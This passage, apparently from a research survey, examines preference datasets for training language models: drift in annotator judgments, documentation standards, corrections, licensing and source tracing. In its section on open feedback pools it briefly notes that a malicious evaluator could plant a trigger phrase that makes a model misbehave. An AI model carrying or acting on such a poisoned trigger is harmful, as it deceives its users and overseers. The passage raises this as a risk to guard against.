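B is an upper limit on how much preferences change over the whole period. If they don't change at all, B is 0, γ is 1 and NS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO. The more they change, the faster the method discounts old data. But the formula needs a value for B, and nobody has measured one for chat data.

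The experiments simulate drift. In one, the team took UltraFeedback pairs, assigned each a random time step from 1 to 100, and labelled the earlier ones with one reward model and the later ones with another. They trained a Llama 2 model on 10,000 of these pairs and tested whether it could predict the newer labels. In another, the preferences shifted gradually from American answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. There, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences and DPO about 55%. In the experiments with sudden changes, NS-DPO's lead reached 20 points when the change came late and affected most pairs.

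These results show that the discount works when drift is large, but not that real labels drift, because the researchers introduced the drift themselves. On UltraFeedback, NS-DPO did no better than DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% or fewer of the pairs. It seems unlikely that four years of changing opinion would reverse 70% of the labels in a general chat dataset. NS-DPO also matched DPO when there was no drift, so trying it may not reduce accuracy much.

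The method also needs a date for every judgment, which is a bigger practical obstacle. A dataset's release date is a poor substitute, since its labels may be much older. The discount is also the same for all subjects, so a pair that contrasts a correct sum with an incorrect one loses weight as fast as a pair about tone, although the sum will never go out of date. A developer could set a separate γ for each kind of task, but would then need to estimate drift for each.

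### Which preference should count?

Even with perfect records of how people's judgments changed, developers would still have to decide which judgment a model should follow. Son and colleagues choose the latest, which is the natural choice for a company whose model will serve people now, and the only sensible one when the facts have changed. But the latest preferences in the training data are already earlier ones by the time anyone uses the model, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that users' preferences keep changing after training ends while the model stays fixed.

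The earlier judgment may also be the better one. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. If they were tired, their first answers were more careful and a model should follow those, but if practice had helped them work out what they cared about, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that which answers to follow depends on why someone changed, and they point out that the recorded choices look the same in both cases.

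A third view is that labels should record the judgment a person reaches after checking an answer or acting on it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, and again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust rating changed for 40 of these conversations and fell for 32. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had so few people and a p-value of 0.045 on only one of the five qualities tested. But it points to a weakness in nearly all the main datasets, whose annotators judged answers they never had to use.

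Considered judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and people may blame an answer for a bad outcome it didn't cause. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe and was disappointed with the meal, which could have been the fault of the recipe or the cook. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that the later rating is the correct one. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that some annotators had no preference to begin with. In that case, neither an early nor a later rating gives a model a preference to follow, and a developer would do better to drop the label than to update it.

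A company with written rules can resolve part of the dispute in practice by relabelling old pairs that conflict with its current rules. Movva and colleagues did something similar with Arena data, relabelling examples in which voters had voted against a refusal of a harmful request. The resulting reward model scored 37% better on the safety part of RewardBench 2, with no loss in overall performance. However, relabelling makes the data fit the developer's standard by overruling the people who voted.

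Where no rule applies, Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, as Meta did for part of Community Alignment and OpenAI did for CoVal. If an annotator preferred an answer because it cited the current law, a later reader can check whether the law has changed. If the annotator preferred it because it sounded kind, the reader can ask people today whether they agree.

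## What do dataset makers document, and who maintains the data?

Later users of a preference dataset depend on its makers' documentation to find out when an annotator judged a pair and under what instructions. Researchers have published several forms for recording such information, most of them meant for any kind of dataset.

### The main documentation standards

The best-known form of dataset documentation is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed that every dataset come with one, as electronic components do, and listed 57 questions for dataset makers to answer. The questions cover the dataset's purpose, its contents and known errors, unsuitable uses, distribution and maintenance, as *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) outlines. Datasheets are still in use, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends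 that organizations admit no training dataset to their registries without one. But the questions are general, and a maker could answer them without explaining how five judgments were combined into one label.

Data statements were introduced in 2018 to document language data and are now in their third version. McMillan-Major and Bender presented that version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), which calls for a description of the annotators and of the people who developed the guidelines. It also calls for the dates of annotation, because the meaning of demographic categories changes. The dates would also help anyone who wanted to give older preferences less weight. The guide asks dataset makers to link to the guidelines, the pay and the agreement figures, and to state what they don't know. If a program did the annotating, it asks them to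 describe the people behind the program's training data as far as possible. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, so only OpenAI could provide that description.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) focuses on annotation. It asks about the precise instructions, the pay, and how individual answers relate to the published labels. Two questions about aging ask whether the annotations may change over time, and which conditions or definitions would make the data less useful if they changed. For the invented pair about the landlord's deposit, a dataset maker might answer that the label follows guidelines from 2022 and would need review if the company changed its policy on legal questions.

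The only list here written specifically for RLHF comes from Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They want companies to disclose five details about human feedback:

- the pretraining process and its data
- how the company selected and trained its evaluators
- how it chose the examples they judged
- what type of feedback they gave, such as comparisons or scores
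- how it checked quality and consistency between evaluators

A separate item on the reward model covers how the company treated disagreement, for example as noise. The list is meant to help auditors assess companies, and Casper and colleagues accept private disclosure to auditors where publication would be risky. It is less useful to someone reusing a public file, because it omits the text of the guidelines, the dates of the judgments and a version number. The missing guidelines are surprising, since the paper describes the choice of instructions as a second layer of arbitrary choice whose effects no public research had examined.

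Dataset cards and Croissant both have room for all this information. Hugging Face's card template has five sections with 17 suggested subsections, one of them about annotation. Cards are ordinary text, which programs can't read reliably. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, stores similar information in fixed fields. Version 1.1 of the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a license, a creator and a publication date but only recommends a version number. The separately versioned *Croissant RAI Specification* defines a Responsible AI extension, which adds fields for annotator demographics, labels per item, the collection period and a maintenance plan. Another standard may follow. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on a proposed draft from September 2025 with a dataset template.

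Documentation does not guarantee good data. Anthropic's documentation of HH-RLHF, for example, reports poor agreement between its researchers and crowdworkers. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that datasheets provide no systematic way to judge quality, and that many dataset makers complete the sections about annotators only superficially.

### Six preference datasets on ten items

The table gives rough scores to six of the datasets described earlier. "Yes" means the makers document the item, "partly" means they leave out something a later user would need, and "n/a" means the item doesn't apply. A dash means the item is unscored, not that the makers left it out.

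| Item | HH-RLHF | OpenAssistant | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | PRISM | Skywork 80K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Pay | – | Yes (unpaid) | n/a | – | Yes | – |
| Full guidelines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collection dates | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Models that wrote the answers | Partly | n/a | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
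| Individual labels | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Agreement | Yes | – | – | Yes | n/a | – |
| Filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Version history | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Maintainer | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | – | Partly |

Missing dates are the most serious documentation gap for anyone worried about stale data. NVIDIA gives the age of HelpSteer3's prompts and tells annotators to judge facts as of July 2024, but it doesn't date each judgment. HH-RLHF has no dates, so a developer using a method like NS-DPO, which discounts older pairs, would have to assign the release date to every pair.

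Anthropic identifies the models behind HH-RLHF only by batch, not for each reply. Each label is one worker's choice, but the file has no annotator IDs, so nobody can check whether a few people account for most of the odd labels. HelpSteer3 keeps the three closest scores for each sample and drops the others. PRISM has no agreement figure because its participants rated replies to their own messages, and nobody else judged the same conversation.

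The Skywork collection merges pairs from existing datasets. Its makers list every source and the number of pairs from each, but users have to find NVIDIA's paper for the guidelines behind a HelpSteer2 pair, and study ArmoRM, another team's reward model, to learn why it preferred an answer. Data statements have a separate element for the documentation of source datasets, which would at least tell users where to look.

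UltraFeedback documents individual labels well because its makers published GPT-4's critiques as well as its scores. The critiques helped Argilla find errors in the overall scores. If the makers had released only the chosen and rejected answers, those errors would have been much harder to see.

"Partly" is a low standard in the last two rows. Hugging Face stores the history of every file, but that history doesn't necessarily explain the changes, and owning a dataset's account is not a commitment to correct the data. Skywork's makers gave their cleaned collection a new version number. OpenAssistant's volunteers published a second release, then closed the project.

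### How complete is documentation elsewhere?

No study described here covers preference datasets alone, but several measure documentation across machine learning. The newest, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 papers that introduce datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read all the papers, and at least three people checked each of its entries for 102 of the papers. The table shows how often a paper contained the information.

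| Information | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read only by the model |
|---|---|---|
| How the data was annotated | 93% | 85% |
| Analysis of annotation quality | 67% | 43% |
| Labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Versioning or maintenance plan | 51% | 35% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Annotation platform | 34% | 34% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |

Most papers describe the annotation, but only about a quarter of those checked report when the data was collected. The true figures for the 500 papers may be lower, because the models in this study tended to fill in fields that a paper didn't document. The checkers often disagreed about whether a paper analyzed the quality of its annotations, so the 67% is less certain than the figures for simpler fields. The 500 papers belong to heavily downloaded datasets, which are probably better documented than average. However, Arda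 and colleagues counted only what the paper contained, and some makers put the missing details on the dataset card.

Studies of dataset cards suggest that many dataset makers don't document their data. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with any text. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of the cards had content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

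That 86.0% is weak evidence of thorough documentation, because a single sentence under a heading was enough to count. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined the content of 321 cards and found that 17% had at least partly filled in the section on how the dataset was created, and 9% had done so for the section on considerations for use. The section on how the dataset was created is where a preference dataset's annotators should be described.

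Yang and colleagues found that 2.1% of the text in the 100 most downloaded cards discusses considerations for use. Arda and colleagues cite them for a different claim, that the responsible AI sections of cards are complete less than 2% of the time.

Fields that a website fills in automatically are far more complete than those left to dataset makers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face. All of them have a creation date and a download count, but only 12.9% have a tag for the task and 10.2% have one for the language. Both tags take seconds to add, so volunteers who skip them probably won't write a page about their annotators.

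Requirements seem to work better. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made Croissant files compulsory for its datasets track, which received 1,995 submissions. Of the initial submissions, 11.9% lacked license information and 4.9% lacked descriptions. The Responsible AI extension was optional, and few authors used it. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that every dataset submission must include a minimum set of the extension's fields, and that reviewers would see a warning if they were missing. The set covers limitations, biases and intended use, which matter for preference data but don't necessarily reveal the guidelines or the individual labels. The rule also applies only to new submissions, so older files, such as those from 2022, are not covered.

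### Versions, corrections and withdrawal

Documentation also goes out of date, and makers have little reason to keep working on a dataset after publication. In *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) reviewed tools and practices up to March 2024. They found that developers often ignore maintenance after the first release, and note that researchers get credit for striking one-off projects. For *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) read the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. None listed errata or explained what happened to older versions. All 25 datasets from Hugging Face had information about updates, but only one gave the period of data collection. The study first appeared in 2023, so practice may have improved since.

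Croissant lets dataset makers identify a version by a three-part number, such as 1.2.0, and by a checksum, a code calculated from a file's contents. The checksum changes if anyone alters even one label. If a developer publishes the checksum of a training file, others can later confirm whether it was the version with the error. If a report names only "UltraFeedback", readers can't tell whether the developer used the original scores, a corrected file or somebody's binarized copy.

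But a checksum can't connect an altered copy to its source. Converting UltraFeedback into pairs produces a new file with a new checksum, even if all the old errors remain. Version 1.1 of Croissant therefore adds links to source data. According to MLCommons (2026), makers can record how a dataset, file or single record came from earlier data, which steps produced it, and which people or programs carried out those steps. A preference pair could have one link for the prompt, one for each answer and one for the judgment.

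Few datasets are likely to have such detailed links yet. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but Arda and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face generate most of it from the data files. A program can find columns called "chosen" and "rejected" in a file, but it can't work out from the file who made the choices.

Even a well-documented correction changes only the file its makers control, as with the corrections to UltraFeedback and Skywork's collection. Suppose a team fixes the label on the deposit pair after a second team has made a binarized copy of the dataset, a third has added that copy to a mixture, and a fourth has trained a reward model on the mixture. The fix reaches the reward model only if all three later teams hear about it and decide to rebuild. If each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, that happens one time in eight. Even then, policies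 trained with the old reward model would still need retraining.

Letting annotators withdraw their data is harder still. *CrowdWorkSheets* includes questions about whether annotators can later remove their data and whether they will be told about changes to the dataset. The maker can remove one person's judgments only if someone keeps a record linking them to that person, and that record is a privacy risk. McMillan-Major and Bender advise reporting demographics for the whole dataset instead of attaching them to individuals. A reasonable compromise is to publish random annotator numbers and keep the key that links them to people private, but this works only as long as someone maintains the key.

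A withdrawal can also change labels that other people helped to make. In the earlier example from HelpSteer3, five annotators gave −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, and the final label was 2. If one of the people who gave 2 withdrew, the remaining scores would be −2, −1, 1 and 2. Any three of these span at least 3 points, so NVIDIA's rules would remove the whole sample. Someone who had only the three retained scores (1, 2 and 2) couldn't repeat this calculation.

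### A shared pool of feedback

*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), by Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, proposes an open pool of feedback that people keep adding to, instead of treating each dataset as finished. The leading companies collect most feedback on language models and keep it private, so outsiders don't benefit from the corrections that users supply every day. The paper looks to open-source software, citizen science and volunteer projects for ways to organize an alternative. Its central idea is that people give feedback on a specialized model they use, which improves that model for them and also adds to the general pool.

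Such a pool would address several weaknesses of one-off datasets. New judgments would cover answers from recent models. If the software recorded the date, the model and the guidelines automatically, volunteers wouldn't have to document them by hand. There would also be an obvious place to publish corrections, although developers would still have to download them.

Constant change would make experiments harder to repeat, since two teams could use the same pool a month apart and train on different pairs. The Croissant specification's rules for live datasets partly solve this. Under these rules, new data doesn't require a new version number, but a correction to old data does, and users who need repeatable results should filter by date.

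Funding is the most obvious obstacle. At the $1.30 per judgment that Banerjee and colleagues used, 10,000 new judgments a month would cost $156,000 a year, and at $10 each, $1.2 million. Neither amount includes software, moderation or staff to answer withdrawal requests. Using volunteers avoids the cost of labels, but a volunteer project can end even after producing a valuable dataset, as OpenAssistant did. Offering contributors access to a useful model instead of money, as the proposal suggests, requires a model good enough to compete with free commercial chatbots.

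Privacy is a larger problem when the feedback comes from everyday use. An annotator assigned to ask about a rental deposit can invent the details, but a real tenant might include an address, a landlord's name and a photograph of the lease. Filters can remove some of this before release, but nobody can remove the rest from every copy afterwards. A delay between contribution and publication would give people time to change their minds, though the data would be slightly older.

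The contributors would also be self-selected. People who donate conversations to a research project probably know more about AI than most users do, and they may share opinions about what a good answer looks like. Recruiting more of them would measure those opinions more precisely but wouldn't make the sample more representative. Paying people in five countries, as Meta did for Community Alignment, gives more control over who takes part but brings back the cost. An open pool is also easier to attack. Casper and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and that data taken freely from a product's users may be biased or poisoned.

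Arena is the closest thing to a running pool. It has collected votes since 2023 and released a new set of preferences in 2026. It has solved the problem of motivating contributors by giving them free answers from good models in return for their votes. But the company decides which votes to publish and when, and outsiders receive occasional batches, not a continuous supply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have built ShareLM, a browser extension for donating conversations with chatbots, which is closer to the open approach they describe.

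Either kind of pool could supply the missing measurement of value drift at little extra cost. Showing the same 200 old pairs to new contributors every few months would cost $2,600 a round, at ten judgments per pair and $1.30 per judgment.

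## What do the licenses allow?

A preference pair can be well documented even if nobody had the right to share it. A license can grant only the rights that the licensor holds, and several people and companies may hold rights in a single pair. The table lists possible legal claims on the invented pair about the landlord's deposit.

| Part | Who might have a claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The forum user who wrote it | Copyright in the wording |
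| Question | The forum | Terms of use that restrict copying |
| Answers A and B | The companies behind the two models | Terms of service or a model license |
| Label | The company that paid the annotator | The labeling contract |
| Collection | The team that selected the pairs | Copyright in the selection and, in the European Union, a database right |

When a team releases a dataset as free to use with attribution, that license covers only the team's own rights. The team can't waive the copyright of a forum user whose question is in the dataset, or release anyone from an agreement with a model developer. If the question names someone, such as the user's landlord, privacy law may also apply.

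Copyright probably covers less of the pair than many people assume. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain that the US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. The Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, so writing the prompt doesn't usually make someone the author of the answer. A model's answer therefore normally has no copyright owner in the United States, and neither does a critique written by GPT-4. A bare verdict such as "A is better" is probably too slight for copyright, whoever gives it. The selection of pairs can be copyrighted if it is creative enough, but that copyright doesn't cover the individual items.

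People may not need a license to use purely synthetic data, so a permissive license may add nothing and the restrictions in a restrictive one may be largely unenforceable. The main legal question is usually what someone agreed to when using the model that generated the data.

### UltraFeedback's MIT label

UltraFeedback is labeled with the MIT license, which was originally written for software and lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and license text with it. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) rated the dataset twice on a scale of seven risk classes. Based on its license alone, UltraFeedback fell into the third-safest class, which allows commercial use. When they also counted its sources, it fell into the riskiest class, which they consider unsuitable even for internal use in a company. They attributed the riskier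 rating to GPT-4 and to Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages from which some of UltraFeedback's sources descend.

The researchers, who work at LG AI Research, score each dataset, model or other source from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on criteria such as permission to modify the data, personal information and known disputes. The score for a whole chain of sources is

R_agg = Σ w_c · min R_c(d)

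where w_c is the weight of criterion c, R_c(d) is the score of source d on that criterion, and the minimum is over the dataset and everything it came from. Suppose there are two criteria, each with a weight of 0.5. A dataset scores 5 on both, but one of its sources scores 1 and 5 and another scores 5 and 1. Each source has a score of 3 on its own, while the chain as a whole gets 1, the lowest possible.

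The formula also doesn't account for quantity, so one paragraph from Common Crawl lowers the score as much as a million would. It is therefore a cautious way to list what a lawyer should check, but a poor estimate of the chance of losing a lawsuit.

OpenAI's models wrote all of UltraFeedback's scores, some of its answers and many of its prompts from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. ChatGPT users typed the prompts from ShareGPT and may own the copyright in longer ones. Other developers' terms apply to some of the answers. The 17 models that wrote them included Llama 2, and Meta's license for it prohibited using its output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped this rule for Llama 3.1 but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name.

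OpenAI's terms of March 2023, seven months before UltraFeedback came out, prohibited using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), which followed in November, kept the ban but made the customer the owner of all output. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement also gives customers ownership and keeps the ban, with a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain a similar ban for individual users.

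The November 2023 terms also included an exception that might cover reward models. Customers could use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they did not distribute the models or sell access to them. A reward model that scores answers arguably fits this description. But a team that published its reward model would lose the exception, and the main ban would probably still apply to a team that used its reward model to train a rival chatbot.

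### Do OpenAI's terms bind someone who only downloads the data?

UltraFeedback's makers had to deal with OpenAI to get GPT-4's scores, but a developer who downloads the file from Hugging Face doesn't. Henderson and Lemley argue that this difference matters because terms of service bind only those who deal with the company. If a customer posts output online, a competitor who never agreed to the terms can train on it. OpenAI can't easily rely on copyright either, because it probably has none in the output and has assigned any it does have to the customer.

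Many people who download UltraFeedback have their own OpenAI accounts, which makes their position less clear. The November 2023 business terms define "Output" as what customers and their users receive in response to their own input, and a later clause adds that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. So on a plain reading, the ban doesn't cover GPT-4 scores that somebody else requested. The March 2023 wording, "output from the Services", is broader and could cover those scores.

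There are also reasons to take the terms seriously. Most US courts hold that people accept a website's terms by using the site if the link to the terms is easy to see. A hosting site could therefore create an agreement by asking users to accept OpenAI's terms before they download a file. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled that copyright law does not prevent a company from enforcing a simple contract about copying, and many courts still follow that ruling. Others, mainly in the Second and Sixth Circuits, have become more willing to strike down contracts that create something like a copyright where none exists.

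Courts may also reject a ban on competition as contrary to public policy, even if they enforce the rest of a company's terms. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled against a software license that forbade customers to compete for 99 years. That ruling depended on copyright, which OpenAI probably doesn't have in its output, but Henderson and Lemley expect judges applying competition law to be suspicious of such bans too.

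Nobody has tested these arguments on model output. As of December 2024, according to Henderson and Lemley, companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order for breach of such terms. If someone in the United States only downloads UltraFeedback, the argument that OpenAI's terms don't apply to them seems stronger than the argument that they do. That argument doesn't help a team that uses an OpenAI model to score new answers, as the Allen Institute did for Tülu 3, because the team is itself a customer. A business that relies on OpenAI's services may also worry more about losing its account than about losing in court. Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 labelled.

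### How NVIDIA avoided the problem

NVIDIA considered these terms before it collected HelpSteer3-Preference. Most of the 17 models that generated the answers had licenses that already permitted commercial use of their output. For two others, Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2, a contract with their developer, Mistral, let NVIDIA publish the answers under a permissive license. NVIDIA chose CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons license that allows any use, including commercial use, with credit to the source.

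Some of the prompts came from ShareGPT conversations, which contained earlier replies from ChatGPT. NVIDIA replaced those replies with ones from its permitted models and showed annotators only the new versions. It also barred annotators from using language models during annotation. This rule was mainly meant to protect the quality of the judgments, but it also helped keep other companies' output out of the labels.

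These measures remove most of the doubt about the answers and labels, but not about the prompts. NVIDIA lists ShareGPT under CC0, which gives up all rights in a work, and WildChat under ODC-BY, a database license that requires credit. ODC-BY doesn't cover rights in a database's individual contents, and a CC0 label doesn't give up a ChatGPT user's rights in a message unless the person who applied it had that user's permission. Most prompts are probably too short or too plain for copyright to protect, but a user who pasted in a chapter of their own unpublished novel would have a better claim.

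Choosing models by license also limited the quality of the data. NVIDIA couldn't include answers from the leading closed models of August 2024 in HelpSteer3 because the models' terms restricted training on their output. Developers who ignored such terms could compare stronger answers, and their data might stay useful for longer.

### Posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange

People wrote the text in the Stanford and Stack Exchange datasets, so its copyright status is clearer than that of model output. Stack Exchange publishes its users' posts under CC BY-SA, which permits commercial use but requires credit, and anyone who shares an adapted version must do so under the same terms. A dataset of these posts can easily comply by naming the authors and keeping the license.

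A model trained on the posts is a harder case. Meta used more than a million Stack Exchange comparisons to train Llama 2's reward models. If those reward models were adaptations of the posts, anyone who published them would have to license them under CC BY-SA. Henderson and Lemley think a model will rarely count as an adaptation in US law, because it would have to be substantially similar to a particular original. The exception is a model that has memorized a text and can reproduce it.

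Reddit users keep the copyright in their posts and give Reddit a license to use them, but they don't give the public a license like CC BY-SA. Reddit can also sue for breach of its terms, as it did when it sued Anthropic in June 2025. Such claims may fail if the person who collected the posts had no account. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that collected public Facebook and Instagram data without logging in. The ruling didn't address the copyright of the people who wrote the posts.

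Training on copyrighted text without a license may be legal in the United States if a court considers it fair use, but recent rulings differ. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) contrasts *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which Meta won a partial victory on fair use, with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which the court rejected the fair use defense of a company whose product arguably competed with the owner of the material.

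None of these three cases was about forum posts or preference data, but *Bartz* suggests that a court may treat training on a text differently from obtaining and storing it. A team that publishes a preference dataset distributes complete copies of other people's posts, and a ruling that training is fair use wouldn't necessarily protect the team. The developer who trains on the dataset may therefore be safer legally than the researchers who shared it.

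### How reliable are license labels on Hugging Face?

Few developers investigate every layer, and most rely on the license label on the download page. Several audits have checked these labels across datasets of every kind, including images, but none reports separate results for preference data.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) worked with legal experts to trace popular datasets back to their creators. More than 70% of the licenses on GitHub and Hugging Face were "Unspecified". Tracing reduced the share of unspecified licenses from over 72% to 30%, which means much of the missing information existed, but not where people downloaded the data. Of the Hugging Face licenses that the project analyzed, 66% belonged in a different use category from the one on the label, and the label was often more permissive than the creator had intended.

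Later audits followed licenses from datasets to models and then to the software that uses them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected information on about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for Python programs that load the more popular models. They counted a conflict when an item's license was incompatible with the license of something built from it. The result depended heavily on whose compatibility rules they used.

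| Compatibility rules | Conflicts from dataset to model | Conflicts from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| European Commission's licensing tool | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| An earlier academic study | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Nearly all the difference in the last column comes from licenses written for AI models, such as Meta's for Llama, which restrict what people may do with a model. The researchers' rules require an application to pass these restrictions on. Older rules, designed for ordinary software, don't cover them. Applications with a permissive license that used such a model account for 85% of the conflicts at this stage, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Many of these applications may contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether their developers distribute the model, and therefore whether they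 have broken its license.

In their February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues examined the simpler question of whether the license was there. They linked datasets to models and applications, and kept the chains in which all three were labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. They downloaded files with names such as LICENSE or README and used a program to search them for a copyright notice and at least 90% of a standard license text.

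| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full license text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets lacked the license text. HH-RLHF, for example, has an MIT label but no license text. OpenAssistant's dataset has the text of the Apache license but doesn't name a copyright holder. The search method doesn't explain the missing texts, because when the researchers scanned every file in 345 datasets, they found only five in which the quicker search had missed all the license information. The more likely cause is that Hugging Face asks uploaders to pick a license from a list for the description page, while GitHub users usually add a separate license file.

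Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they aren't lawyers, argue that a license label without the license text leaves the permission ambiguous. Ordinary copyright may then apply, under which only the owner may copy the work. A missing file doesn't establish infringement, though, and an owner who chose the MIT label would have trouble persuading a judge that nobody was allowed to use the data. The omission is a bigger problem for people who redistribute the data, because the license requires them to include a notice that they never received. Even when a dataset had both the license text and the notice, only 16 of 58 linked models kept the notice. For datasets like HH-RLHF, the owner could fix the problem in minutes by adding a file.

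Missing information about training data is harder to repair. Of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 136,890 (7.1%) named any training dataset in the field meant for it. The total includes huge numbers of uploads that hardly anyone uses. Among roughly 152,000 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of such a model, the researchers could link about 26% to a dataset, sometimes only through an ancestor. A model that names one dataset may also have trained on several others. So for most models, nobody outside the team can check whether the developers respected the license of a preference dataset.

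A July 2026 study by Jewitt and colleagues found that 62.3% of 232,270 traceable chains from dataset to model to application included at least one item with no declared license. A popular dataset appears in thousands of chains, so this does not mean that most datasets lack a license. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for almost 90% of the cases in which a model with a definite license was built on an unlicensed dataset.

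In the remaining chains, every item had a license. Permissive licenses reached the application 95.1% of the time, but each type of license with stronger conditions did so in less than 7% of cases. Share-alike terms, the kind that cover Stack Exchange posts, appeared at the start of 15,678 chains and at the end of 739. The researchers call this loss of conditions "license laundering". However, they tracked labels rather than legal status, and if a trained model isn't an adaptation of its data, its developers may have been free to choose another license.

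Kim and colleagues built a program to follow a dataset's whole life cycle automatically. It reads web pages about the dataset, finds its sources and their licenses, and repeats the process for each source. They tested it on 216 popular datasets by comparing its lists of sources with lists that five legal experts had agreed on. The overlap, meaning the entries on both lists as a share of all entries on either, was 81% for the program and 64% for lawyers working alone. The program took under a minute and cost $0.29 per dataset, while the lawyers took 40 minutes and cost $207.

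They then ran it on 3,612 datasets, most of them among Hugging Face's most downloaded, and on everything those datasets came from. This gave 17,429 datasets, models and other items, of which 5,534 had at least one known source. By their own licenses alone, 2,852 of these were suitable for commercial use, but 605 of the 2,852, or 21%, still qualified once the researchers also considered their sources. Both numbers depend on Kim and colleagues' scoring system, which scores an item on each criterion by its worst source, so a more lenient system would pass more items.

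The system can also give a dataset a worse risk class if its card lists every source than if it lists none, because a dataset without known sources keeps the class set by its own license. The program found no sources for 1,526 of the 3,612 datasets it started from.

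## What would it take to trace a model's preference data to its sources?

Checking the age, errors or licenses of a dataset's sources requires knowing what those sources are. Researchers record them in a lineage graph, G = (V, E), where V is a set of datasets (nodes) and E is a set of links between them. A link from dataset A to dataset B means that A supplied material for B. For example, the route described earlier from ShareGPT through UltraFeedback to Dolci-Instruct-DPO has two links. Researchers can follow the links forward from a faulty dataset to everything the fault may have affected, or back from a model's training data to possible causes of its odd behavior.

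### How AI agents build a lineage graph

Dataset makers usually mention their sources in papers, description pages, blog posts or code, often under informal names. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents (language models that can search for and fetch documents) to turn these mentions into a graph. They began with 83 popular text datasets that developers use after pretraining, and their system put each one through four steps.

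1. The system checks that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and that it hasn't already processed it. It dates the dataset by its upload or its paper, whichever came first, and doesn't look for the sources of anything older than 2020.
2. One agent searches the dataset's description page for links to papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetch those documents and remove irrelevant text.
3. Several agents look for datasets that supplied material, ignoring any that the makers only tested on or compared with. For each source, they record its name, how the makers used it, the supporting evidence, and a confidence score that reflects the strength of the evidence and the credibility of the document.
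4. Another agent merges duplicate records and matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers. It deletes any link whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it, and people review links with low confidence. Each new source then goes through the same steps, until the system reaches datasets with no known sources.

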